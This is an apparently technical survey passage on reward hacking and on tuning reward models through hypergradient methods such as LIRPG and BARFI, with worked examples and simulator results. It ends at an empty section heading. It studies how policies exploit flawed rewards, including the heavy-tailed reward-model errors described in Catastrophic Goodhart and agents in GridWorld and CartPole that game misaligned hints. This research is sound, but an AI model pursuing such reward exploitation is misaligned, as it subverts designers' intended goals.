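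Suppose a designer adjusts a reward model so that a policy trained on it asks more clarifying questions. If the new reward ranks all policies as the old one did, the adjustment has not changed which policies are best. If it ranks any of them differently, the two rewards are hackable with respect to each other, unless one is constant. A designer therefore cannot require a tuned reward to be unhackable relative to the original and also expect it to favour different behaviour.

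If a proxy reward is hackable, some change in behaviour raises the proxy reward while lowering the true reward, but training may never find that change. Skalse and colleagues say their definition is arguably too strict because it also counts behaviour that nobody expects training on the proxy to produce, such as a dishwashing robot solving climate change, which would have high true reward and low proxy reward.

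*Correlated Proxies* (2024) uses a more lenient definition. The proxy must correlate with the true reward on the behaviour of a reference policy, and hacking occurs when optimising the proxy makes the true reward lower than the reference policy's. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) uses this definition to prove that its repaired reward cannot be hacked. The three-reply example meets the definition, since the correlation starts at 0.88 and quality falls from 0.743 to 0.4 in the limit. This definition is more practical, but under it a policy barely better than the reference counts as a success.

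### Errors with heavy tails

In the three-reply example, a large enough β keeps quality above its starting level. But *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) shows that limiting the KL divergence can fail completely if the reward model occasionally makes enormous errors. The title refers to Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

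The learned reward is U = V + X, where V is the true value of a reply and X is the error. The result depends on how quickly the probability of an error falls as its size grows. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding x shrinks more slowly than any decaying exponential function of x. Other distributions, such as the normal distribution, are light-tailed.

If the reference model's rewards are heavy-tailed, then for any target M and any ε above zero, there is a policy whose average reward exceeds M and whose KL divergence from the reference model is below ε. The proof constructs one. It moves a small probability, c/t, onto replies with rewards above t. This adds at least about c to the average reward, and the divergence is roughly

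(c/t) · log(1/P(U > t))

For a heavy tail, the logarithm grows more slowly than t, so the divergence shrinks to zero as t grows.

Suppose errors exceed x with probability 1/x³. Moving 1% of the probability onto replies with errors above 1,000 adds at least 10 to the average reward and gives a divergence of about 0.15. Moving 0.01% onto replies with errors above 100,000 also adds at least 10, but the divergence is only about 0.0024. If errors exceeded x with probability e⁻ˣ, a light tail, either change would give a divergence of about 10.

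A policy this close to the reference model behaves almost identically to it nearly all the time. If true value is light-tailed, the policy's average true value is therefore no higher than the reference model's in the limit, even though its reward can be arbitrarily high. The theorem proves that such policies exist, but Kwa and colleagues think that training with an ordinary KL penalty may well produce a different kind of policy. They consider the failure more likely when the designer caps the KL divergence or adjusts β to hold it at a fixed level.

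They also prove that if the errors are light-tailed and independent of true value, and true value has no upper limit, then weakening the penalty raises true value without limit. This can fail when the errors are not independent of true value, even if they average zero at every level of it. In their counterexample, true value follows a standard normal distribution, and the errors have a standard deviation of 2 when true value is between −1 and 1 and are zero otherwise. Extremely high rewards then come almost entirely from large errors on mediocre replies, so selecting for higher and higher reward brings average true value back to zero.

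Kwa and colleagues examined which case applies in practice, using two open reward models with 1.4 billion and 7 billion parameters. They scored 30,000 random sequences of word fragments with each model, and used the larger one to score 16,000 sequences generated by Llama 7B-chat. The scores looked mostly light-tailed, though the larger model's results on random text were ambiguous. The researchers also searched for text that the larger model would overrate. A policy that used the best text they found 1% of the time would have a divergence of 13.35 but raise average reward by less than 0.03. The search covered a tiny part of the possible text, so it could have missed worse errors.

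Limiting the reward to a fixed range rules out heavy tails, but the reward then cannot distinguish between outcomes beyond the limit. This matters for applications such as a trading system whose real gains and losses are heavy-tailed. A limited range also does not prevent overoptimisation. In the three-reply example, all the scores lie between 0.48 and 0.64, but overoptimisation still occurs because the errors depend on quality.

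### Accurate models that teach slowly

A reward model can also mislead when it ranks replies correctly but gives them nearly equal scores. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) studies this through reward variance, the variance of the reward model's scores over the replies that a policy gives to a prompt. This equals half the average squared difference between the scores of two sampled replies. Accuracy depends only on the order of the scores, not on how far apart they are.

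Small distances make training slow. Suppose each reply has its own adjustable number, called a logit, which sets its probability relative to the others. Training on the reward alone changes reply y's logit at the rate

π(y) · [r(y) − average r]

If all the probable replies score about the same, the policy hardly changes. The bracket is close to zero for each probable reply, and π(y) is close to zero for a rare reply, even one that scores far above the average.

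Razin and colleagues prove that the time needed to raise the average true reward by a given amount grows at least in proportion to the variance raised to the power of −1/3. Cutting the variance by a factor of 1,000 therefore makes this minimum time ten times as long. They rule out the possibility that training starts slowly and then speeds up by showing that low variance also makes the higher derivatives small, so the gradient cannot grow quickly.

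For example, suppose a second reward model scores the good, fair and poor replies 0.502, 0.501 and 0.500, which is the correct order. At β = 0.1, even the best policy for this model reaches an average quality of only 0.744, barely above the starting 0.743, while the best policy for the flawed reward model reaches 0.824. Multiplying the second model's scores by 100 would fix this, so a fair comparison has to put the models on the same scale first, as Razin and colleagues do in their experiments. But rescaling does not help a model that spreads its scores widely over improbable replies and barely separates the probable ones.

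A second theorem shows that, for any starting policy, a reward model that ranks every pair of replies correctly can take arbitrarily long to improve the policy, while another that ranks almost every pair wrongly improves it quickly because it gives one good reply a much higher score than all the rest. The speed depends on how probable that good reply is at the start. A third theorem shows that the better of two reward models can depend on the starting policy. If each model rewards a different good reply, each works well only for policies that already produce the reply it rewards some of the time. The second and third theorems assume a separate logit for every reply, and all three assume exact gradients, which real training only estimates from samples.

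To test whether the effect appears in real training, the team used Pythia-2.8B, a 2.8-billion-parameter language model, as the policy. ArmoRM, a stronger reward model, served as the ground truth. The team trained five reward models on different mixtures of outputs from the policy and other models. They made a sixth by compressing ArmoRM's scores without changing their order, which gave it perfect accuracy and the lowest variance.

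After one pass through the training prompts, reward variance had a correlation of 0.83 with the gain in true reward, while accuracy on other models' outputs had a correlation of −0.51. The negative correlation is partly due to the sixth model, which was included to separate accuracy from variance, and six models are a small sample for estimating a correlation. The perfectly accurate model improved the policy much more slowly than less accurate ones. Early on, training on one of the learned reward models worked better than training directly on ArmoRM's scores. With longer training, the gains from learned reward models levelled off sooner and could reverse. Policies trained with more accurate models also tended to reach a given true reward with less divergence from the starting policy.

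A rising average reward can also mislead when the reward is exactly right. *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (2026) analyses a case in which the second-best reply starts out twice as probable as the best one and most other replies earn nothing. As training moves probability away from the replies that earn nothing, the average reward rises throughout, but the second-best reply gains so much more probability than the best one that the ratio between them becomes enormous.

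### Choosing a reward model by accuracy

A reward model's accuracy depends on which pairs are used to test it. In the three-reply example, it is 92% for pairs sampled from the untrained model and 33% if each of the three possible pairs counts once. Razin and colleagues found a similar problem in their experiment. Of the five reward models, the one trained only on other models' outputs was the most accurate on such outputs (76%) and the least accurate on the policy's own (59%). Models with this pattern were poor at training the policy and tended to cause overoptimisation.

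Testing on the policy's own outputs is therefore better, but the test goes out of date as the policy changes. A reply that makes up 2% of the samples before training can make up most of them afterwards. The designer has to repeat the test as training proceeds, and should check most closely the replies whose scores have risen most.

The size of the score differences needs checking too. In the experiment with six reward models, the average of accuracy and reward variance correlated at 0.94 with the gain in true reward, more strongly than either did alone. High variance alone does not show that a reward model is good. Razin and colleagues trained several language models with four public reward models, one of which had the highest variance for every language model. Training with that reward model increased its own score the most, but it was too inaccurate to produce the largest gain in true reward.

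The same experiment shows why a single ranking of reward models is of limited use. The four reward models scored between 65.4 and 90.9 on RewardBench, an accuracy benchmark, and the one that produced the most true reward differed between language models. However, best-of-N samples several replies and keeps the highest-scoring one without training the policy. A perfectly accurate reward model is always optimal for this method because it uses only the order of the scores. For reinforcement learning, the direct test is to train the intended policy on each candidate reward model and measure its behaviour, although noise in the measurements can make an inferior candidate look best.

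## How gradients are passed from behaviour back to the reward model

The main ways of computing a hypergradient differ in how they work out the trained policy's response to a change in the reward.

### The chain rule and one worked step

Write θ for the policy's parameters and θ*(φ) for their values after the inner loop has trained the policy on the reward model r_φ. Write L for the outer loss, a number that is low when the policy behaves as the designer wants, such as minus the behaviour measure B. If φ affects the behaviour only through the policy, the chain rule splits the hypergradient into two factors:

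dL/dφ = (dL/dθ at θ*) · (dθ*/dφ)

The first factor is how the behaviour depends on the policy. A designer can estimate it with an ordinary policy gradient. They sample replies, score them with the behaviour measure and work out which changes to θ would make the better-scoring replies more probable. The measure only has to supply scores, so it can be a classifier's yes-or-no label or a person's judgement.

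The second factor is how the trained policy depends on the reward. If the policy and the reward model each have a million parameters, this factor is a table with a trillion entries, so practical methods compute its product with the first factor without writing out the table.

For the clarifying-question assistant, both factors are single numbers. Suppose that before training the assistant asks a question on 10% of ambiguous requests, β is 0.1, and the reward model scores every question higher than every direct answer by a gap g. Let θ be the log-odds of asking, log(p/(1 − p)), where p is the probability of asking. By the formula for the best policy, training raises θ by g/β to θ*, so dθ*/dg is 1/β, or 10.

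Let the outer loss be (p − 0.8)². At a gap of 0.2, the trained assistant asks with probability 0.451, and the derivatives are:

- dL/dp = 2 · (0.451 − 0.8) = −0.698
- dp/dθ = p(1 − p) = 0.248
- dθ*/dg = 10

Their product, the hypergradient, is −1.73. It is negative, so a larger gap would reduce the loss. One gradient step of size 0.1 raises the gap from 0.2 to 0.373, and a policy trained on the new reward asks with probability 0.822. The next step brings the probability down to 0.813, and each later step roughly halves the remaining error.

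A step of size 0.5 would raise the gap to 1.06, and the assistant would ask more than 99.9% of the time. The hypergradient at that gap is only 0.0009, because a policy that almost always asks barely responds to a small change in the gap. The outer loop would need well over a thousand steps to recover from a single step that was too large.

### Differentiating through one policy update

No formula is known for θ*(φ) when the policy is a neural network. The substitute that needs the least computation is to calculate how φ affects the next policy update instead of the whole training run. *On Learning Intrinsic Rewards for Policy Gradient Methods* (Zheng, Oh and Singh, 2018) does this with an algorithm called LIRPG. The agent trains on a game's score plus a learned bonus, and the outer loop adjusts the bonus to raise only the score.

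In each round, the agent plays an episode and makes one policy update on the combined reward:

θ′ = θ + α · (policy gradient for score plus bonus)

Here α is the learning rate. The algorithm treats the old parameters θ as fixed, so φ affects θ′ only through the bonuses in the second term, which is easy to differentiate. LIRPG multiplies this derivative by the gradient of the score at θ′ and uses the product to update φ. In single-step episodes, the bonus for an action rises when the policy change that makes the action more probable would also raise the score.

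In principle, measuring the score gradient at θ′ requires a second episode, played with the updated policy. Zheng and colleagues instead reuse the first episode and correct for the change in policy by weighting each action by the ratio of its new probability to its old one. LIRPG therefore needs little more computation than ordinary training, and it keeps only one update in memory. The derivation does not guarantee convergence.

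One update can be a poor guide to a whole training run. In the clarifying-question example, the gradient of the inner objective with respect to the log-odds is

p(1 − p) · [g − β(θ − θ_ref)]

where θ_ref is the reference model's log-odds. At the reference policy the KL term is zero, so one update with a learning rate of 1 raises the log-odds by 0.09g. The derivative with respect to the gap is then 0.09, compared with 10 at convergence. At a gap of 0.2, the hypergradient comes out at −0.0115 instead of −1.73.

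A larger outer step cannot make up for this, because the derivatives are too small by different factors on different prompts. If the assistant starts with a 50% probability of the target behaviour, one update gives a derivative of 0.25. If it starts at 1%, the derivative is 0.0099. At convergence, the derivative is 10 in both cases. The one-update estimate therefore mostly changes the reward on prompts where the probability starts near 50%, and has little effect where the target behaviour is rare.

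The estimate can also lead to the wrong reward. If the outer loop restarted the policy from the reference model each time and measured behaviour after one update, it would keep raising the gap until a single update reached 80%. That takes a gap of about 40, and an assistant trained to convergence on such a reward would almost always ask. LIRPG avoids this by starting each round from the previous round's policy. If both loops settle in this example, they settle at the correct gap of 0.358, since at any other gap either the policy or the reward would still be changing. Until they settle, the reward suits the current policy and may not suit one newly started from the reference model.

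Differentiating through more updates reduces the error, but many updates may be needed. At a gap of 0.2 and a learning rate of 1, the log-odds need about 220 updates to cover 99% of the distance to their final value. The straightforward method stores every intermediate policy. For a language model with 7 billion parameters at two bytes each, the 220 copies alone would take about 3 terabytes. Gupta, Chandak and colleagues (2023), in *Behavior Alignment via Reward Function Optimization*, built a version that differentiates through the whole sequence of updates, but they advise against it because the computation and memory it needs grow with the number of updates.

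### Differentiating at the converged policy

The method they recommend, BARFI, ignores the path and uses only the end point. When training has converged, the policy update is zero. Write Δ(θ, φ) for the update that the inner algorithm would make to θ under the reward r_φ, so that Δ(θ*(φ), φ) = 0. If φ changes slightly, θ* has to shift by just enough to keep the update at zero. The two effects on Δ therefore cancel:

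H · (dθ*/dφ) + A = 0, and so dθ*/dφ = −H⁻¹A

H is the derivative of the update with respect to the policy's parameters, and A is its derivative with respect to the reward model's parameters. This method is called implicit differentiation because the equation defines θ* without giving an explicit formula for it.

In the clarifying-question example, the update is the expression above, p(1 − p) · [g − β(θ − θ_ref)]. The bracketed term is zero at convergence, which leaves H = −βp(1 − p) = −0.0248 and A = p(1 − p) = 0.248. The derivative is therefore −A/H = 10, which matches the exact formula, and calculating it requires no record of the training steps.

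For a policy with d parameters, H has d² entries, and inverting it directly takes on the order of d³ operations. When the update is the gradient of an objective, H is that objective's Hessian, the table of its second derivatives. BARFI needs only the product of H⁻¹ with one vector, the first factor in the chain rule. To approximate it, the algorithm uses the Neumann series, the matrix version of 1/(1 − x) = 1 + x + x² + … With M = −H,

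M⁻¹ = η · [I + (I − ηM) + (I − ηM)² + …]

where I is the identity matrix and η is a scaling factor. Each further term requires multiplying M by a vector, which standard software can do without ever constructing M, at a cost similar to that of an ordinary gradient. Computation and memory then grow only in proportion to the number of parameters.

The series converges if M is positive in every direction and η is small enough, but it converges slowly in directions where the objective is nearly flat. If a direction has one fortieth of the largest curvature, ten terms recover 22% of the correct value and a hundred recover 92%. Stopping after n terms gives the same answer as differentiating through n updates made at the converged policy, so the truncation problem remains, but BARFI avoids storing the intermediate policies and estimates the derivative at the end of training.

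Gupta and colleagues assume that the inner algorithm converges and that H has an inverse. Both assumptions depend on regularisation. Without a KL penalty, the assistant in the example switches from never asking to always asking as the gap passes zero, and the derivative is zero at every other gap. A weak penalty can still leave the derivative close to zero, and with β = 0.01 and a gap of 0.2, dp/dg is about two millionths. Gupta and colleagues add either a penalty on large policy parameters or a bonus for randomness, so that the best policy changes gradually with the reward.

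In practice they run a fixed number of updates, which may stop short of convergence. They argue that the resulting error stays limited if the final policy is close enough to the fixed point, and they start each inner loop from the previous policy to help it get close. They do not prove how fast the outer loop converges.

BARFI differentiates the update rule the designer uses, so the tuned reward can compensate for that rule's flaws. Many policy-gradient algorithms leave out a discount factor that the exact gradient contains, and the resulting update is not the gradient of any function. Gupta and colleagues prove that some choice of reward and discount factor turns the flawed update into the correct one. But the reward in their proof depends on the current policy, so it would have to change throughout training. A reward that corrects one algorithm's bias could also bias another algorithm.

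This gradient is zero for some changes to the reward. Gupta and colleagues prove that potential-based shaping does not change the expected policy gradient, provided the potential is constant at the end of an episode. The corresponding entries in A are therefore zero, so the outer loop does not move φ in those directions. Because many values of φ can be equally good, BARFI also learns the discount factor used in the inner loop and penalises large values. This favours rewards that show immediately whether an action was good.

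### Replacing the inner loop with a penalty

Shen and colleagues avoid differentiating the best policy at all. They treat the reward model and a working policy π as two separate things to optimise, and charge the working policy for falling short of the best one:

minimise L(π) + λ · [V*(φ) − V(π, φ)]

V(π, φ) is the average reward of π under r_φ minus the KL penalty, and V*(φ) is the highest value any policy can reach. The difference V*(φ) − V(π, φ), called the value penalty, is zero only when π is optimal for r_φ. λ sets the weight on the value penalty.

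The gradient of the value penalty with respect to φ is simple:

(average of ∇r_φ under the best policy) − (average of ∇r_φ under π)

In multi-step problems, these averages are discounted sums over each policy's own trajectories. The derivative of the best policy does not appear because a small change to an optimal policy has no first-order effect on its value.

The outer loss L pulls the working policy toward the target behaviour and away from the policy that is best for the current reward. The reward update then raises the reward for whatever the working policy does more often than the best policy, and lowers it for whatever it does less often. This moves the best policy toward the working one.

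In the clarifying-question example at a gap of 0.2, the best policy asks with probability 0.451. With λ = 100, the working policy that minimises the combined objective asks with probability 0.467. The gradient with respect to the gap is 100 times the difference between the two probabilities, or −1.65. With λ = 10 it is −1.16, and with λ = 1,000 it is −1.72, close to the exact hypergradient of −1.73. These figures assume the working policy settles before each reward update, whereas Shen and colleagues' algorithm updates the policy and the reward together.

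A larger λ therefore makes the answer more accurate but the problem harder to optimise, because the largest step the theorem allows shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/λ. To keep the value penalty below a tolerance δ, λ has to grow in proportion to 1/δ.

Their alternative, the Bellman penalty, scores the working policy's choice in each state by how much reward would follow if the best policy took over afterwards. With this penalty, λ needs to grow only in proportion to 1/√δ, so reducing the tolerance by a factor of 100 takes a λ 10 times as large, not 100 times. But the two penalties measure the shortfall differently, so equal tolerances do not mean equally good policies. When a language model's whole reply counts as one step, there are no later steps, so the two penalties are identical.

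Neither penalty requires second derivatives. But estimating the gradient requires a nearly optimal policy for the current reward, so the algorithm trains a second policy at every outer step and keeps both policies in memory.

### Using the formula for the best policy

Classical results on implicit differentiation assume a bowl-shaped inner problem, which reinforcement learning does not have. Yang, Gao and Yuan (2025), in *Bilevel Reinforcement Learning via the Development of Hyper-gradient without Lower-Level Convexity*, show that the bowl shape is unnecessary if the inner objective includes a bonus for randomness, known as entropy regularisation. The best policy is then unique and has an exact formula:

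π*(a | s) = exp([Q*(s, a) − V*(s)] / τ)

This is the Boltzmann policy. V*(s) is the highest regularised value that a policy can achieve from state s, and Q*(s, a) is the highest value after taking action a there. The temperature τ sets the strength of the bonus and plays the same part as β. Taking logarithms and differentiating gives

∇ log π*(a | s) = [∇Q*(s, a) − ∇V*(s)] / τ

Yang and colleagues prove that ∇V*(s) is the discounted sum of the reward's gradients along the path the best policy takes from s. ∇Q*(s, a) is the same sum when the first action is a. One can therefore estimate both without a Hessian, by running the trained policy and adding up ∇r_φ instead of r_φ.

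The formula becomes simpler still when a whole reply is one step, and it also holds with a KL penalty. If b(y) is the behaviour measure's score for reply y, then

d(average b)/dφ = (1/β) · covariance of b(y) and ∇r_φ(y)

with the replies sampled from the trained policy. A parameter of the reward model matters to the extent that changing it raises the scores of replies that show the behaviour more than those of other replies. In the example, b is 1 for questions and 0 for answers, and raising the gap by a small amount raises the reward of questions by that amount. The covariance is p(1 − p), or 0.248, and dividing by 0.1 gives 2.48. Multiplying by dL/dp, −0.698, gives the hypergradient of −1.73 again.

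Sampling adds noise to the hypergradient. With 100 replies, the estimated rate of asking has a standard error of about 5 percentage points, which gives the hypergradient a standard error of about 0.21. Behaviours that the policy rarely shows are a greater difficulty. If the trained assistant asks a question on one request in a thousand, a sample of 100 replies has about a 90% chance of containing no questions, in which case the estimated covariance is zero. The designer would need either far more samples or a starting model that asks more often.

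The proofs by Yang and colleagues require finite sets of states and actions and a policy that can assign any probabilities to the actions in each state. A neural network may be unable to represent the exact Boltzmann policy, and then the derivatives of Q* and V* no longer follow the simple recursion. *Hypergradient-based Bilevel Reinforcement Learning with Improved Sample Complexity*, from July 2026, replaces these derivatives with two functions that still follow it. Its algorithm learns these functions much as it would learn the values of states and actions, but with the reward's gradient in place of the reward.

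The substitution leaves an error that depends on how closely the best available network matches the Boltzmann policy, both in its probabilities and in how they respond to φ. More data does not remove this error, though a more flexible network can. The learned functions are also difficult to use in practice because each must predict the reward's gradient, which has one component per reward-model parameter. With a million parameters, each function has to predict a million numbers. When a whole reply is one step, the covariance formula makes these functions unnecessary.

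### When the reward changes its own training data

In the examples so far, φ affects the outer loss only through the policy. It enters twice when the outer loss is how badly the reward model predicts preferences between samples of the current policy's behaviour. If ℓ(d, φ) is the prediction loss on a pair of samples d, the full gradient is

average of ∇ℓ(d, φ) + average of [ℓ(d, φ) · ∇ log P(d)]

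P(d) is the probability that the trained policy produces the pair. The first term improves the predictions on the current pairs. The second accounts for the fact that changing the reward changes the trained policy, and so the pairs it produces. Ordinary pipelines, including the one Christiano and colleagues used, fit the reward model to the pairs they have and leave out the second term. If the dataset is fixed, the second term is zero, because the pairs do not depend on φ.

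PARL, an algorithm that Chakraborty and colleagues published in 2024, includes the second term. It computes how the policy changes with φ by implicit differentiation, using second derivatives of the reinforcement-learning objective. According to the July 2026 paper, this scales poorly to models with many parameters, and PARL assumes that each reward has a unique best policy. The penalty and closed-form methods can optimise the same outer loss using only first derivatives.

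Including the second term gives the correct gradient of the outer loss, but does not always make the reward model more accurate. Suppose labellers prefer a clarifying question to a direct answer 70% of the time and have no preference between two questions or between two answers. The assistant again starts by asking questions 10% of the time, with β = 0.1. Fitting the reward model without the second term gives a reward gap of 0.85, which correctly predicts the 70% preference. An assistant trained on that gap asks questions 99.8% of the time, so nearly every new pair contains two questions. The reward model can only predict 50% for such a pair, which gives a loss of 0.693.

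With a gap of about 0.28, the assistant asks 65% of the time, and almost half of the pairs are mixed, containing one question and one answer. Mixed pairs are easier to predict, so the average loss falls from 0.693 to 0.672, its minimum. The full gradient therefore leads to this gap, even though it makes the predictions for mixed pairs worse, with the reward model predicting that labellers prefer the question 57% of the time instead of 70%. In one simulator experiment by Yang and colleagues, a reward model trained with the full gradient also predicted preferences less accurately, although the policy trained on it earned a higher true score.

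If the behaviour measure does not depend directly on φ, the first term is zero and the second is the entire gradient. In that case, a pipeline that leaves out the policy's response to the reward computes a gradient of zero.

### What the guarantees promise

Most of the convergence theorems bound the squared length of the hypergradient, averaged over the outer steps. In the table, ε is that bound. The rates omit constants and, for sampled data, logarithmic factors.

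| Method | Work for each reward update | Memory | Main assumptions | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One policy update (LIRPG) | One policy update and its derivative | One update | One update indicates the effect of further training | None |
| Implicit differentiation (BARFI) | Inner training, then one Hessian-vector product per series term | Proportional to the number of parameters | Inner training converges; H has an inverse | Exact derivative at convergence with the full series; no rate |
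| Implicit differentiation (PARL) | Inner training and second derivatives | Grows quickly if the Hessian is stored | Unique best policy for each reward | About 1/ε outer steps |
| Penalty | Nearly optimal training of a second policy | Two policies | Finite states and actions; smooth objectives | About λ/ε outer steps, for the penalised objective |
| Closed form, finite case | Nearly optimal inner training, then sampled reward gradients | Policy and reward-gradient estimates | Finite states and actions; entropy bonus | About 1/ε outer steps with exact averages, or 1/ε^1.5 with samples |
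| Closed form, neural policies | Inner training and two learned gradient functions | Policy and both functions | Inner gradient is small only near the optimum; best policy shifts smoothly | About 1/ε outer steps and 1/ε² samples, plus representation error |

The number of samples matters most when each one requires running a robot or generating a long reply. In the finite case, the sampled version of Yang and colleagues' algorithm needs about 1/ε^3.5 samples, so halving ε multiplies the data needed by about 11. The same change multiplies it by four for the July 2026 algorithm and by eight for the best earlier penalty method in its comparison. These are guaranteed upper limits, and an algorithm may need fewer samples in practice.

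The July 2026 paper also assumes the Polyak-Łojasiewicz condition for the inner loop. This requires the squared gradient to be at least a fixed fraction of the gap between the current value and the best achievable one, so the gradient cannot be tiny while the policy is far from optimal. A policy that almost always takes a bad action can violate this condition. In the example without a KL penalty, the inner gradient is p(1 − p)g, which is close to zero for an assistant that almost never asks, even if asking would earn much more reward. The theorem rules this out by assuming that the policy never gives an action an extremely small probability. This assumption is harder to justify for a language model with an enormous number of possible replies.

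The hypergradient can be small even when the loss is large. In the clarifying-question example, the squared hypergradient is below one millionth both at a gap of 1.06, where the assistant practically always asks, and at a gap of −0.8, where it asks about once in 27,000 requests. Both points would pass a convergence test with ε set to one millionth, although the loss at the second is 0.64, almost the largest possible for a target of 80%. A designer should therefore check the loss as well, and start the outer loop where the policy still varies its behaviour.

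Reaching the lowest possible loss guarantees only the behaviour that the loss measures. Suppose the reward model has a single adjustable bonus for asking, which applies to both clear and ambiguous requests. A bonus of 0.358 makes the assistant ask on 80% of ambiguous requests, but if it started by asking on 2% of clear requests, it would ask on 42% of them with the bonus. The outer loss would still be zero because it doesn't include clear requests. Adding them would solve the problem only if the reward model had parameters that distinguish clear requests from ambiguous ones.

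## Simulator experiments with gradient-tuned rewards

A simulator computes the true score for everything an agent does, so researchers can train a policy on a tuned reward and then check how well the policy performs the actual task. In a video game, the true score is the game's own score. For a simulated robot, it is often the distance the robot moves. In the earliest of these experiments, the outer loop also used the true score to tune the reward, which a designer without such a score could not do.

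### Learned bonuses in games and robot tasks

In 2018, Zheng and colleagues tested LIRPG, which adds a learned bonus to the task score, on 15 Atari games. They compared it with the same learning algorithm trained on the game score alone, averaging five runs of 50 million steps per game. LIRPG scored higher on all 15 games, and by more than 10% on nine of them, on a scale based on human scores. A learned bonus might help merely by encouraging the agent to stay alive, so the team also tested agents that received a constant bonus for every step survived. LIRPG outscored these agents on every game except Space Invaders and Asterix.

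The Atari comparison gave LIRPG an advantage, though. For each game, the team tried six values of one LIRPG setting and four of another and reported the best result, while the baseline kept its default settings. If the team tried all 24 combinations and every combination worked equally well, the best five-run average would still exceed a typical one by almost 0.9 times the standard deviation between runs. Some of the smaller improvements could therefore be due to chance.

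The robot experiments are fairer. They used five tasks in MuJoCo, a physics simulator. The agent received its accumulated score only every 20 steps, which makes it harder to learn which actions earned it. LIRPG used the same settings on every task, whereas the team chose the best constant survival bonus for each task. Over ten runs of a million steps each, LIRPG beat the baseline on four tasks and did worse on Ant, a four-legged robot. It also beat the constant bonus on four tasks and roughly matched it on HalfCheetah, a two-legged runner.

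In another test the policy trained on the learned bonus alone. Compared with training on the bonus and the score together, it did about as well on three tasks, better on HalfCheetah, and worse on Hopper, a one-legged robot. A constant survival bonus could not have produced these results, because it gives the robot no reason to move forward. But removing the score may have changed the reward less than it seems, because the team had multiplied the score by 0.01, while the bonus could be as large as 1 on every step.

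Of Zheng and colleagues' experiments, this test comes closest to training a policy on a reward model. But the outer loop still used the true score to adjust the bonus, and the bonus and the policy changed together throughout, so the result does not show that the final bonus could train a new policy from scratch.

### Correcting a designer's hint

Gupta and colleagues studied what happens when a designer adds a hint to the task score and the hint turns out to be a bad one. In their main experiments, the reward that BARFI tunes has three parts:

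φ₁(s) + φ₂(s) · score + φ₃(s) · hint

The outer loop adjusts φ₁, φ₂ and φ₃ to maximise the true score. Because all three depend on the state s, it can reduce or reverse the hint's effect in states where the hint does harm. The experiments compared BARFI with two simpler methods: adding the hint directly to the score and using it as the potential in reward shaping.

In CartPole, an agent pushes a cart left or right to balance a pole and earns a point for every step that the pole stays up, to a maximum of 500. The team built a controller that solves the task. The well-aligned hint gives 5 points for each push that matches the controller's choice and −1 for each push that doesn't. The misaligned hint reverses both signs.

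In MountainCar, a car with a weak engine has to rock back and forth to build up enough speed to climb a hill. It scores 1 for reaching the top and 0 otherwise, so the average score is the fraction of attempts that succeed. The well-aligned hint rewards accelerating in the direction of motion, and the partly aligned hint rewards speed.

| Task and hint | BARFI | Hint added to score | Hint used for shaping |
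|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole, well aligned | 487.2 | 498.9 | 8.98 |
| CartPole, misaligned | 475.5 | 9.04 | 500 |
| MountainCar, well aligned | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.00 |
| MountainCar, partly aligned | 0.90 | 0.63 | 0.00 |

BARFI was the only method that did well in all four cases. Simple addition was slightly better on CartPole when the hint was good, but it failed when the hint was misaligned. A correct push then earned 1 − 5 = −4 points and a wrong one earned 1 + 1 = 2, so the agent learned to let the pole fall after about nine steps.

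The table has no row for an agent trained on the score alone, so we can't tell from the CartPole results whether BARFI benefited from the good hint or mostly ignored both hints. BARFI's two CartPole scores differ by 11.7, which is less than their reported uncertainties (9.4 and 15.5) combined. The learning curves for these two tasks are averaged over 20 runs.

### Why shaping reversed the hint

On CartPole, shaping failed with the good hint and succeeded with the bad one, the opposite of simple addition. The guarantee that shaping preserves the optimal policy requires a potential that depends only on the state, and the CartPole hints depend on the action. The team used a direct extension of the usual formula, which adds

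γh(s′, a′) − h(s, a)

to the reward for each step. Here h is the hint, s and a are the current state and action, and s′ and a′ are the next ones.

Gupta and colleagues point out that because γ is below 1, this sum is negative when the agent follows the good hint at every step, which may discourage correct actions. But with a hint of 5 and a γ of 0.99, the penalty is only 0.05 per step, compared with the 1 point the agent earns for keeping the pole up.

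A much larger effect arises because policy-gradient algorithms credit each action only with the rewards from its own step onward. In the formula above, the positive term for an action is part of the previous step's reward, so the action gets no credit for it. The negative term is part of the action's own reward and does count. The good hint therefore lowers the return credited to a correct push by 5 and raises the return credited to a wrong push by 1. This difference of 6 points probably outweighs the effect of a single push on how long the pole stays up, since the agent can usually correct a mistake on the next step. The bad hint reverses the signs, so shaping favours correct pushes by 6 points. The perfect score of 500 was therefore an accident, produced by a bad hint and an invalid use of shaping.

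The same reasoning applies to the well-aligned hint in MountainCar, which also depends on the action. It does not apply to the partly aligned hint, because that one depends on speed, which is part of the state. Shaping with the partly aligned hint is valid but does not help, because it leaves the expected policy update unchanged. An agent that never reaches the top still learns nothing on average. BARFI succeeded on 90% of attempts with this hint, which suggests that it made some use of the hint.

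### What the tuned rewards learned

In another of Gupta and colleagues' experiments, the learned weights show how BARFI corrected the reward. The agent's task in GridWorld is to move from the bottom left corner to the top right, where it earns 100 points and the episode ends. The hint gives 50 points each time the agent enters the centre. The designer might intend this to encourage progress toward the goal, but three visits to the centre are worth more than reaching it. An agent trained on the score plus the hint learned to circle the centre and did not solve the task. BARFI learned weights that turned the hint into a penalty, which removed the incentive to circle.

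A second GridWorld hint was wrong in only part of the grid. Near the start it rewarded the agent for being far from the goal, and near the goal it rewarded getting closer. BARFI's weights cancelled the hint near the start. A single weight for the whole grid could not have done this without also cancelling the useful part. The GridWorld results average 40 runs.

The team also tested BARFI on HalfCheetah, with a neural network as the policy. The true score was forward movement, and the hint was a penalty on the force the robot used. With the standard penalty, all the methods learned to run. When the team made the penalty four times as large, only BARFI and the version that differentiates through every policy update made progress on average over 15 runs. This shows that BARFI can handle a larger policy, but the reward had only two adjustable numbers, a constant and the weight on the penalty,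 which a designer could tune by trial and error.

None of these experiments matched the baselines' computation to BARFI's. For every three new episodes, BARFI made 15 policy updates on stored data and then estimated the hypergradient with a five-term series. More computation would not help simple addition with the misaligned CartPole hint, because the combined reward favours the wrong actions. More computation might have narrowed the gap on MountainCar, where simple addition already succeeded 63% of the time.

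The 15 updates may also be too few to reach the convergence that the derivation assumes. BARFI still worked on these small tasks, but it was sensitive to the learning rates of both the policy and the reward.

### Learning from simulated preferences

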